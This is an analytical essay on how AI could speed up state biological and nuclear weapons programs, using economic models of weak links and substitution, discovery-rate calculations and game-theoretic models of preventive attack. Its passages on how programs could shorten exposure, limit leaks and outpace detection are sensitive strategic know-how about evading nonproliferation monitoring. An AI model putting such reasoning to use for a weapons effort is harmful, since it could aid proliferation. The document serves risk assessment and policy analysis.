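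Tacit knowledge is skill that a person acquires by doing a task and can't easily put into words. An experienced scientist may judge by eye that an experiment is going well without being able to explain how. Written procedures leave such judgements out, so a laboratory that receives the documents without the people has to learn to make them again. Tacit knowledge also transfers poorly from civilian research to weapons work, and from one agent to another.

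A new Soviet institute in the 1970s recruited leading specialists from a nearby university. Experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained the staff, who still spent about five years learning skills that civilian laboratories did not use. Americans who had started without such teachers told Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. The programs differed in many other ways, and both figures come from people's memories, but the comparison suggests that experienced teachers can save years.

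Knowledge also needs an organisation where it can circulate. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss Ouagrham-Gormley's distinction between influences inside the program, such as its structure, management style and how well its teams understand each other, and outside influences, such as foreign help, money and the priority that political leaders give the work.

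The Soviet program suffered from rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy. Staff concentrated on following the correct procedures, and some faked their results. The American program had little unified management, poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and a generally low priority. Secrecy is especially damaging because the steps a hidden program takes to avoid detection can, in Ouagrham-Gormley's account, "conflict with knowledge production". Staff can't learn from a neighbouring laboratory if they aren't allowed to talk to the people in it. She found the same obstacles in smaller programs, including South Africa's.

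These histories show that organisation matters, but they don't show that it alone sets the result. Despite its troubles, the Soviet program produced agents on an industrial scale. Its tens of thousands of staff apparently made up for some of the waste, which couldn't happen if organisation were a strict weakest link. *Book review*, an essay on Ouagrham-Gormley's book, describes the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs as failing at one or more levels. That description also fits several moderate obstacles better than one decisive step.

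An exercise from the interviews supports the same conclusion. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would need to know, obtain or recruit someone to do, and by the end he had changed his mind, though no single step had been decisive.

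Later nuclear weapons programs took longer than earlier ones, even though they had more public science and better equipment to draw on. The political scientist Jacques Hymans reported in 2012 that all seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years.

Hymans blamed management. In states with weak institutions, leaders tend to treat scientists as personal servants, set impossible deadlines and reward loyalty over competence, which destroys the professional standards that difficult research requires. Eden points to a similar finding in Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraq and Libya, where scientists who feared their dictators gave unrealistic accounts of progress and timelines. Both nuclear programs failed, though in different ways.

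However, comparing dates can't settle the cause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and states that began later faced inspections, export controls and diplomatic pressure that the earlier ones had mostly escaped. They were also poorer on average, and three successes are too few for a reliable average. The record does show that better general knowledge was not enough to make programs faster, since any benefit was outweighed by the combined effect of whatever had become worse.

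The age of these programs is another reason for caution in applying their histories to AI. The American biological program ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s. In 2016, Eden asked whether Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions about practical skill would still hold with new gene-editing tools, and suggested examining in detail which skills each tool still requires. The same question applies to AI systems that can watch an experiment and comment on it, which did not exist when any of these programs ran.

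### Whether AI could relieve an organisational constraint

An organisational fault lowers the performance of many stages at once, so fixing it would improve them all. In the invented program, if better coordination increased every stage's capacity by a quarter, Stage C, which limits output, would improve too, and output would rise from 4 to 5 units a year. Help with organisation is therefore unusual because it can improve the binding step even when nobody knows which step that is.

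AI could provide some of this help. A system with access to a program's records could answer questions across departments and keep some knowledge available after staff left. It could also let a smaller team do the same work, which would ease the conflict between secrecy and learning because fewer people would need clearance or have to share what they knew. A state that recruits for loyalty, as Iraq did by the mid-1980s, might use AI to make up for some of the competence it had turned away.

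Practical skill is harder to supply, because nobody wrote most of it down. Training on published work would give a model little information about tasks that exist only in secret programs. Only a state with archives and veterans from an earlier program could give its own system some of that experience. If the Soviet institute saved years mainly because of its teachers, AI would help most where good teachers, or good records of what they taught, already exist.

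Much of the delay in a badly run program is time when nobody is working on the problem. Suppose a ten-month stage includes six months of waiting for clearances, deliveries and decisions. If AI doubles the speed of the other four months of work, the stage takes eight months, a speedup of 1.25. To shorten the waits, officials would have to delegate decisions or trust more people, and a government afraid of its own staff may refuse to do either.

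Outsiders will rarely know which of these constraints is binding. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that knowing whether AI is lowering them is even harder. State programs add another difficulty, because the decisive facts may concern a minister's temper or a rivalry between two institutes, which no test of an AI model can measure.

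AI could also make a bad organisation worse. Scientists who are afraid to report failure could use it to produce convincing accounts of progress with little effort. Leaders could use AI to check those accounts against laboratory measurements, but they would have to want the truth, and scientists in Iraq and Libya had good reason to think their leaders did not.

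## Partial substitution: why the models agree on small gains and part on large ones

In a real program, strength at one stage can often partly make up for weakness at another, which the weakest-link model assumes never happens. Fewer mistakes at one stage can reduce the time spent checking at the next, and a production line that wastes less can run on a smaller supply. Economists describe this partial compensation with a formula that includes a sum, a kind of product and a minimum as special cases.

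### The constant-elasticity formula

Let xᵢ be the performance of stage i, measured so that a higher number is better. Each stage has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Overall performance F is:

F = (w₁x₁ʳ + w₂x₂ʳ + … + wₙxₙʳ)^(1/r)

The number r determines how well the stages can substitute for one another. At r = 1, F is a weighted sum. As r approaches 0, F approaches a weighted geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ. As r falls toward minus infinity, the worst stage counts for more and more, and F approaches the minimum. Charles Jones (2010) points out in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that F approaches the maximum as r rises toward plus infinity. This is the rule for an OR gate when a program takes its best route.

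The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how far strength at one stage can make up for weakness at another. If improving one stage becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to improving another, an elasticity of 0.5 means that a cost-conscious planner shifts the balance toward the cheaper stage by 0.5 percent. The formula is called "constant elasticity" because this number is the same at every level of performance.

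Suppose one of five equally weighted stages falls to half its strength. To keep F unchanged, the other four have to improve by 12.5 percent at r = 1, by 19 percent near r = 0 and by 33 percent at r = −1. At r = −4 no improvement is enough, because F would reach only 75 percent of its old value even if the other four became infinitely good.

For a schedule, the value of r follows from arithmetic. When stages run in sequence, their months add up, so the overall speed is the harmonic mean of the stage speeds, weighted by each stage's share of the time. The additive model of a schedule, including Amdahl's law, is therefore the formula with r = −1 when performance means speed. A value of r = 1 describes stages that can replace each other completely, like two factories that make the same part.

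### A 10 percent gain and a tenfold gain

The table shows the factor by which F grows when AI improves four of five stages that have equal weights and start with equal performance.

| r | Elasticity | Type of average | Four stages up 10% | Four doubled | Four up tenfold | Four infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | weighted sum | 1.080 | 1.80 | 8.2 | no limit |
| near 0 | 1 | geometric mean | 1.079 | 1.74 | 6.3 | no limit |
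| −1 | 0.5 | harmonic mean | 1.078 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5 |
| −4 | 0.2 | close to the minimum | 1.076 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| minus infinity | 0 | minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 10 percent gain at four stages raises the total by about 8 percent in every row except the last. A tenfold gain multiplies the total by between 1 and 8.2.

Calculus explains the agreement. For small changes, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of percentage gains:

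percentage gain in F ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the percentage gain at stage i, and sᵢ is that stage's current share of the sum inside the brackets, wᵢxᵢʳ / (w₁x₁ʳ + … + wₙxₙʳ). When all stages start equal, each share is the stage's weight and the result doesn't depend on r, so the weights matter more than the choice of formula. For example, if four stages each have a weight of 0.2 and a gain of 10 percent, they contribute 2 percent each, or 8 percent in total.

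The value of r affects the total through a correction of roughly (r − 1)/2 times the variance of the gains across stages. In this example the variance is 0.0016, so at r = −4 the correction lowers the total by about 0.4 percentage points. The variance grows with the square of the gains, so halving every gain cuts the correction to a quarter. If every stage improves by the same proportion, the variance is zero and all versions give the same total, even for a tenfold gain.

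How small a gain has to be for the models to agree depends on r. At r = −100, a 10 percent gain at four of five equal stages raises the total by only 1.6 percent, because a 10 percent lead is already large enough for the fifth stage to hold back the total. In the extreme case, the strict minimum, improving four of five tied stages by any amount doesn't raise the total at all, because the fifth still limits it.

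### When one stage starts behind

Real stages seldom start out equal. The yearly capacities in the invented program are 20, 15, 4, 10 and 12 units, and Stage C has the 4. Suppose that the stages can partly make up for one another, so that the formula applies to these capacities with equal weights. Stage C's share then depends heavily on r:

| r | Stage C's share | Total gain if all stages except C improve 10% | Total gain if only C improves 10% |
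|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| near 0 | 20% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| −1 | 45% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| −4 | 96% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| minus infinity | 100% | 0% | 10% |

At r = −4, an outsider could hardly tell this program from a strict weakest-link one, even when gains are small. The small-gain rule still holds, but the worst stage now gets nearly all the weight because the stages start out unbalanced.

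An analyst who can observe the shares doesn't need to know r to predict the effect of a small gain. In the sequential schedule, for example, Stage C takes 36 of 72 months, so its share is 50 percent. If the analyst knows only how well each stage performs, they have to assume a value of r to work out the shares, and a wrong assumption can change the predicted gain from 5 percent to nearly zero.

The shares also change as AI improves. With five equal stages and r = −1, the stage that AI doesn't help starts with a share of 20 percent. After a tenfold gain at the other four, its share rises to 71 percent. Many small gains at the same four stages amount to a large gain, so an analyst who keeps using the original shares will overestimate the effect of the later gains.

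### Two meanings of "multiplicative"

The geometric mean and the product of success chances both involve multiplication, but they give very different results. If five equally weighted stages each improve by 10 percent, their geometric mean also improves by 10 percent, whereas if each stage's chance of success rises by 10 percent, the chance of completing all five rises by 61 percent.

The results differ because a geometric mean of five stages gives each gain a weight of one fifth, while a product gives each a weight of 1, so its weights add up to 5. The product is the geometric mean raised to the fifth power. In the invented program, the geometric mean of the five chances is 0.64, and 0.64⁵ gives the program's overall chance of about 10 percent.

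A geometric mean suits quantities such as output, where doubling every input should roughly double the result, while a product suits a program that has to pass every stage. The models agree on small gains only when they are averages, whose weights add up to 1. Raising the chance of success by 10 percent at four of five stages raises the product by 46 percent, whereas every average except the minimum rises by about 8 percent. An analyst who measures uplift in chances of success therefore can't rely on the 8 percent figure.

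*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) contains both versions. In the main version, the qualities of all tasks multiply in full, so small differences in skill become large differences in output. A variant raises the product to a power smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of tasks, so differences in skill become smaller differences in output. Kremer left the choice between them to measurement and expected the answer to vary by industry.

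### Economists on weak links

Kremer named the O-ring theory after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the theory, making a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that survives the worker's task. Output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. With ten tasks, workers with a q of 0.90 preserve 35 percent of the value, and those with a q of 0.95 preserve 60 percent. Workers who are 5.6 percent more skilled therefore produce 72 percent more.

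In this theory quantity can't replace quality, so a state can't always make up for weak specialists by hiring more of them. Kremer also showed that a good worker is worth most among other good workers. Raising the last of ten tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 3.2 percentage points of value if the other nine are at 0.95, but only 1.9 points if they are at 0.90. By the same logic, AI help at one stage adds more to a strong program than to a weak one, as long as the strong program still has room to improve at that stage.

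Kremer found that when tasks are done in sequence and workers can discard faulty items along the way, the best workers end up at the later stages, where a mistake ruins more accumulated work. Kremer also noted an exception to the rule that a worker's skill is worth most when coworkers are skilled too. If one worker is another's backup, skill in one makes skill in the other less valuable, just as gains on two alternative routes overlap.

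Kremer's theory fits several facts about wages and firms, including the enormous productivity gap between rich and poor countries, though he acknowledged that each may have other causes. Charles Jones replaced Kremer's fixed rule with the constant-elasticity formula to vary how strongly tasks depend on one another. A sock factory needs machines, thread, electricity, permits and buyers, and trouble with any of them can cripple it. But the harm from weak links often turned out smaller than expected, because firms can partly work around them. A state program with money and several suppliers has similar options.

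### Automating some tasks and not others

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applied the formula to research, which he modelled as a large set of tasks that either people or machines perform. For small improvements in machines, the small-gain rule holds with shares of spending as the weights, so progress speeds up in proportion to the machines' share. That share is about a third in the United States and other rich countries, so machines that are 10 percent better speed up research by about 3 percent.

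For large gains, the result depends mostly on r. At r = −1, infinitely good machines doing a third of the work would make progress only 2.25 times faster, because people would still do the rest. The whole-economy formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives only 1.5 for the same share and the same r. The two results differ because Benjamin Jones lets the research team move its money between tasks. Infinite productivity at a third of the work multiplies the total by 1.5, and spending the freed third of the budget on the remaining tasks multiplies it by 1.5 again.

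The same flexibility would help a weapons program. With five equal stages and r = −1, a tenfold gain at four of them multiplies the total by 3.6 if the budget for each stage is fixed, and by 4.9 if the program can move money freely between stages. For a 10 percent gain, moving money makes almost no difference. A secret program may not be able to move much, since staff with clearance for one institute can't simply start work in another.

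Automating more tasks helps more than perfecting the ones that machines already do. Benjamin Jones considers a field where people do half of the tasks, machines take a third of the spending, and r is −1. If infinitely good AI took over a quarter of the tasks people do, progress could speed up at most fourfold. If it took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225-fold. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over about half of the tasks people do, however well it did them.

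Charles Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which corresponds to an r of about −2.3. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive would then raise output by less than a fifth, whereas with an elasticity of 0.75 output would more than triple. They justify 0.3 partly with the history of computers, whose share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, their share would have risen.

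Gains at one task can also change the value of gains at another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker whose output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the saved time on the others. A specialist who divides 40 hours equally among five tasks has eight hours for each, and if AI takes over one, the other four get ten hours each. AI could therefore improve a task it can't perform, and an average of AI's ability across tasks would miss that improvement.

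Even with partial substitution, the long-run result can be close to a strict minimum. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research with an elasticity of 0.61 and two kinds of progress. AI can perform a larger share of the tasks, or it can do more work per unit of computing on tasks it already performs. If both kinds continue for long enough, the slower one determines the overall rate of progress. So even if tasks can partly replace each other today, a bottleneck may still form once the gaps between them become very large.

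Weak links slow a state that is building a weapon, because it has to complete every stage. Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links can also make harm easier, because an attacker may need to break only one. A state that wants to sabotage a rival's weapons program therefore has an easier task than the rival building the weapon.

### Why nobody has measured the elasticity of a weapons program

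To estimate an elasticity, an economist has to observe how results change as inputs or their prices vary across many similar projects. Benjamin Jones takes r = −1 from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median value of about −1. That study examined differences in the people on a team rather than in the quality of its machines, so even for ordinary research the figure is only a rough guide to AI.

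Weapons programs offer far less data. Hymans, for example, counts only 17 dedicated nuclear projects. Governments hide what they spend on each stage, the stages differ from one program to the next, and the outcome is often just success or failure.

Better data might not settle the matter either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well computing power and researchers can replace each other at four AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing. One version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning the two replace each other easily. Another, based on how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, gave −0.10. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean the two can't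 replace each other at all.

When the stages are balanced, every version except the strict minimum predicts nearly the same result from small gains, so r can't be estimated from them. With a 25 percent gain at four of five equal stages, the total rises by 20 percent at r = 1 and by 17 percent at r = −4. Ordinary variation between programs would hide that difference. The predictions would differ clearly only if the gains were very large and uneven.

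Computing has already provided one such gain. Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. If calculation had a weight of only 5 percent in a weapons program, an improvement of that size would make the program 2.5 times as fast near r = 0, but only 1.05 times as fast at r = −1. The slower pace of the nuclear projects that began after 1970 fits a negative r better, but the evidence is weak because much else had changed and some of the states involved had poor access to good computers.

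## How gains in time, cost, scale and concealment affect one another

Each calculation so far has followed one quantity, such as months or yearly output, from the stages to the whole program. A gain in time, cost, scale or concealment also changes the other three, so scoring the four separately and adding the scores would give a total that means little. Money saved on one task can pay for speed or capacity elsewhere. A faster program is exposed to discovery for less time, while a larger one employs more people and buys more equipment, so outsiders notice it more easily.

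Adding scores for separate gains can mislead, whether one gain produces another or undermines it. If AI saves a program money and the program spends that money on working faster, an analyst who credits AI with both the savings and the speed counts the same gain twice. Giving full credit for a faster schedule may also overlook that the rush made the program easier to find.

### The chance of staying hidden

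Suppose outsiders discover hidden programs at a constant rate of h a year. Divide a program that lasts T years into n short intervals of equal length. The chance of discovery in any one interval is about hT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

chance of staying hidden = exp(−h × T)

exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The invented program has a discovery rate of 0.10 a year and lasts six years, so its chance of staying hidden to the end is exp(−0.6) ≈ 55 percent.

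The result depends only on h × T, the program's exposure, so cutting the time by a fifth helps exactly as much as cutting the discovery rate by a fifth.

| Change | Discovery rate (a year) | Years | Exposure | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 55% |
| A fifth less time | 0.10 | 4.8 | 0.48 | 62% |
| A fifth less time, rate a fifth lower | 0.08 | 4.8 | 0.38 | 68% |
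| A fifth less time, rate a quarter higher | 0.125 | 4.8 | 0.60 | 55% |
| A fifth less time, rate half again as high | 0.15 | 4.8 | 0.72 | 49% |

Working 1.25 times as fast does not make a program less likely to be caught if it also makes the program 1.25 times as visible at any given time. If the program becomes 1.5 times as visible, it is more likely to be caught than on the slower schedule.

The same percentage cut in time improves a slow program's chance of staying hidden more than a fast one's. At a detection rate of 0.10 a year, a 17-year program has an 18 percent chance of staying hidden, and cutting its time by a fifth raises that to 26 percent, a factor of 1.4. For the six-year program, the same cut raises the chance by a factor of only 1.13.

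The slowness of weapons programs may also explain part of the record of nuclear inspections. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early international safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, outsiders discovered the weapons programs behind them, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Weak monitoring can be enough when it has many years to work, but it would catch fewer programs if AI made them much shorter.

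If the discovery rate differs between stages, the total exposure is the sum of each stage's rate multiplied by its duration. Suppose Stage C has a rate of 0.16 a year and the other stages have a rate of 0.04. The total exposure is still 0.6, but making Stage C 1.25 times faster now raises the chance of staying hidden to 60 percent, while the same speedup at all the other stages raises it only to 56 percent. The binding step for concealment is the stage with the most exposure, which may not be the longest or the most expensive.

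Overlapping the stages shortens the hypothetical program to four years. If the risk comes from the program's existence, for example because any of its staff might talk, the chance of staying hidden rises to 67 percent. But if each active stage adds its own risk of 0.10 a year, running two at once doubles the rate while they overlap. Total exposure is then 0.6 however the stages are scheduled, so the overlap saves two years but does not improve concealment.

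### What savings can buy and what growth can cost

A cost uplift of 1.25 at every stage saves the invented program 20 units. If shortening Stage C costs 2 units a month, as in the earlier example, the government can use that money to cut ten months from the schedule and raise the chance of staying hidden from 55 to 60 percent. It could instead spend the 20 units on extra capacity, but the savings can't cover both.

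Lower costs can also raise the chance of success by allowing more attempts. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, compares two ways of looking for a breakthrough in mathematics. A small team of experts might cost a million dollars for one promising idea. AI agents might generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, so using them makes sense even if each idea has a tiny fraction of the team's chance of success. A thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success.

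That arithmetic holds only if the answers are easy to check and the attempts don't all share the same blind spot. At a physical stage, every attempt takes time and materials. If the invented program could repeat Stage C once after a failure, the stage's chance of success would rise from 0.3 to 0.51, a factor of 1.7. But the second attempt adds three years of exposure, so the chance of finishing undetected rises by a factor of only about 1.5. Faster attempts would add less exposure and bring that factor closer to 1.7.

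Growth also raises the risk of exposure because more people can give the secret away. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how quickly large conspiracies fail. According to a University of Oxford summary, Grimes used three exposed conspiracies, including the US surveillance project Prism, to estimate that each person has about a four in a million chance of exposing the secret. If that is taken as a yearly rate, a program of 500 people, the size of Iraq's biological program, would have about a 2 percent chance of a leak in ten years. With the 65,000 people of the Soviet program, the chance would be about 90 percent.

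These figures are rough. Grimes deliberately overestimated the number of people involved and how long they kept the secret, which makes the rate too low. But his estimate could not include secrets that never came out, which makes the rate too high. Secrecy inside the Soviet program also meant that far fewer than 65,000 people could have exposed it. A mathematical error discussed in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) affects only groups whose size changes over time.

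The effect of AI on visibility therefore depends on whether a government uses it to reduce staff or to expand production. If four people do the work of five, the risk of leaks falls by a fifth. If the government keeps all five and expands production, the risk of leaks stays the same, and extra buildings and purchases may raise the discovery rate. A government can't get the full benefit of both concealment and scale from the same productivity gain.

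### The combined calculation

The separate results for time, success, capacity and discovery can now go into one calculation:

expected yearly output = chance that every stage succeeds × chance of staying hidden × yearly output of a finished program

It assumes that the stages run one after another, that the discovery rate is constant, that discovery always ends the program, and that outsiders are no more likely to discover a program that would fail than one that would succeed. It ignores discovery after production begins.

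Suppose AI raises every stage's chance of success by 10 percent, cuts every stage's duration by a fifth, lowers the discovery rate by a fifth and raises every stage's capacity by a quarter. The last column shows what happens if Stage C's duration, chance of success and capacity don't improve.

| Quantity | Without AI | AI improves every stage | AI improves every stage except C |
|---|---|---|---|
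| Chance that every stage succeeds | 10.4% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| Duration (years) | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Discovery rate (a year) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chance of staying hidden | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| Chance of finishing undetected | 5.7% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| Yearly output if finished (units) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected yearly output (units) | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Overall factor | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

When AI improves every stage, better odds multiply the chance of finishing undetected by 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. Lower exposure multiplies it by 0.68 / 0.55 ≈ 1.24, so the two gains together double it. Extra capacity contributes another factor of 1.25, which raises expected output to 2.5 times its original level, although no single improvement exceeds 25 percent.

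Without help at Stage C, output stays at 4 units a year, since C still limits it. Better odds at the other four stages contribute a factor of 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46, and lower exposure contributes 1.18. The program still improves by a factor of about 1.7, so the weakest-link model applies to output, which is one factor in the product, but not to the whole product.

Cost is not in the table because the value of savings depends on what the government buys with them. It should have its own score only if money is the limit, as when a government can afford 80 units but not 100.

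The table also treats capacity and concealment as independent, which favours the program. If the larger output raised the program's detection rate to 0.15 a year, 50 percent higher than without AI, its chance of staying hidden would be 49 percent and its chance of finishing undetected 8.1 percent. The overall factor would fall from 2.5 to 1.8.

Success and secrecy may also both depend on how well a program is run. If well-run programs are more likely to succeed and better at keeping secrets, multiplying the average chance of success by the average chance of secrecy understates the chance of finishing undetected, as with other shared causes.

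### Detectors also gain from AI

Analysts use AI to search satellite images, and intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to find suspicious purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project that looked for signs of nuclear proliferation in public data. Front companies and forged documents can disguise a purchase, but the buyer still has to use ordinary trade and financial systems, which leaves traces. If AI and pattern-recognition tools raised the discovery rate by a quarter, they would cancel the concealment benefit of running the program 1.25 times faster.

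*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between states' ability to hide a nuclear program, which starts at a score of 20, and the world's ability to detect one, which starts at 50. The hiding score follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120. The detection score rises only in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to improve monitoring in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

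The gap between the two scores, hiding minus detection, determines the chance that outsiders detect an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detection is 98 percent when hiding is ten points behind detection, 55 percent when the scores are level, and 12 percent when hiding is ten points ahead. Small technical gains therefore matter little while detection is well ahead, but a great deal when the scores are close.

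In the model, states make an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, as would happen if ten technically advanced states each had a 0.5 percent chance of starting one each year. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years, for three rates of improvement in concealment.

| Doubling time of the hiding score | Ordinary detection upgrades | Larger, earlier upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Larger upgrades, more attempts |
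|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

A short calculation reproduces the first column. Once hiding overtakes detection, the chance of detection soon falls to about 10 percent, so each further year adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 expected undetected attempts. With ordinary upgrades, hiding overtakes detection after 6.3, 4.4 or 1.1 years, depending on how fast hiding improves. That leaves 3.7, 5.6 or 8.9 years in which states can usually hide, and multiplying these by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 expected attempts. In this model, faster AI progress raises the risk mainly because hiding overtakes detection sooner.

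The larger detection upgrades add 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. If concealment improves at the slowest rate, they keep detection ahead for the whole decade. If it improves at the fastest rate, concealment still overtakes detection, only about four months later than it otherwise would. When concealment improves quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling its size does.

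The highest figures are based on the assumption that states will notice when hiding becomes easy and that the rate of attempts may then rise up to fourfold. Allison and Herzog chose that multiplier because it seemed plausible, as there is no precedent to measure it from. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Their formula implies that this change would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 6 percent, because the chance of escaping detection would fall from 90 to 85 percent.

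Allison and Herzog call the model a framework for thinking rather than a forecast. It lets hiding rise as high as 120, while ordinary upgrades raise detection only to 59, so hiding must eventually overtake detection. A critic could reasonably reject those assumptions. Another objection is that past programs often struggled to absorb new technology. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. That addresses the shortage of skills better than it addresses the bad management that Hymans blamed for slow nuclear programs.

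The model also leaves out program duration and the chance of technical failure, so any attempt that escapes detection counts as a success. Its percentages describe the whole world over a decade, so they aren't comparable with the 11.4 percent for the invented program.

### How a rival reacts to a faster program

A discovered program may continue for years while its rivals decide what to do. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a state that watches an adversary develop a new weapon. Because war is costly, the state prefers to wait while success looks distant, but it has more reason to attack as success approaches. If it waits, the adversary may finish sooner than expected. Bas and Coe argue that the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s partly because it expected the Soviets to need much longer.

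A program therefore has two things to hide, its existence and its progress. Even a rival that has discovered the program is less likely to attack if it can't tell when success is near. The discovery rate measures only how well the program hides its existence.

Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), divide the program into two stages. Suppose that in each period a program in the second stage has a chance λ of finishing. If it does not finish, the rival has a chance σ of learning that it has reached the second stage, and then attacks. The program survives the period unfinished and unnoticed with probability (1 − λ)(1 − σ), and the next period offers the same odds. Adding up the chances of finishing in each period gives:

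chance of finishing before an attack = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)(1 − σ)) = λ / (λ + σ − λσ)

If λ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the program finishes first 71 percent of the time. Raising λ by a quarter, to 0.25, increases this to 77 percent.

In the full model, the rival may also attack on suspicion if it goes too long without news. A small speedup doesn't change how long the rival will wait, so it makes the weapon more likely. A large speedup usually makes the rival attack so much sooner that the weapon becomes less likely and war more likely. AI that greatly accelerated a program could therefore reduce the program's chance of success.

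In the model, both sides know the odds, so that result depends on the rival knowing about the speedup. If a state hid its use of AI, or its rivals doubted that AI helped, the rivals would have no reason to attack sooner, and the program would keep the whole benefit.

Better monitoring by a rival can also help the program. Suppose an impatient rival attacks after a single period without news, and the program has a 0.2 chance per period of completing its first stage and a 0.3 chance of completing its second. With a 10 percent chance of news each period, the program gets its weapon 6.5 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance, it does so 10 percent of the time, because the rival more often learns that the program is still in its first stage and decides to wait. This happens only when monitoring is poor and the rival is impatient. In most other cases, better monitoring makes the weapon less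 likely.

The historical record gives the theory some support. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe found preventive attacks in about 6 percent of cases when intelligence estimates put a program less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent when success looked further away. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success looked near.

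But even at the higher figure, no attack followed in 94 percent of those cases. Sanctions, sabotage or diplomacy may stop a program instead, but the assumption that discovery always ends it is clearly too strong. If discovery ended the invented program only half the time, its chance of finishing would be 8.0 percent without AI and 14.0 percent with the full set of improvements. The improvements would multiply its chance by 1.75 instead of 2, because staying hidden would matter less.

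### Less time to respond

Outsiders need time to respond, so a discovery near the end of a program may come too late. If they need two years to stop the invented six-year program, they have to discover it in the first four. Shortening the program by a fifth, to 4.8 years, shortens that period from 4 years to 2.8, a reduction of 30 percent. At a discovery rate of 0.10 a year, the chance that outsiders find out too late or not at all rises from 67 to 76 percent. A program three times as fast would take only two years, and no discovery after its start would come in time.

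Some responses take much longer than two years. Generous and colleagues write that even modest changes to an American warhead typically take a decade, and that the first of a new class of submarines, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. They say defence planning relies on two clocks, one for the state's own projects and one for the technology available to its adversaries, and they expect AI to put the two out of sync. A government that needs ten years to build a defence already has to start before an adversary begins a six-year weapons program.

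In a study of nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that an agreement is most likely when a program is still rudimentary or when rivals believe it is close to success. The later deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects to be offered it will refuse the early deal. If AI shortened the early stages, rivals would have less time to offer the early deal, and the state wouldn't have to wait as long for the more generous one.

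## What AI trials show about single steps and whole chains

The speedups and better odds in the invented program are assumptions. Trials of AI models can replace some of them with measurements, but most trials cover a single task, and the additive, multiplicative and weakest-link models give different estimates of how much a gain at one task helps a whole program. The most informative trials measure both the separate steps and the complete sequence, so they can show whether a gain at one step improved the final result.

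### From written plans to laboratory work

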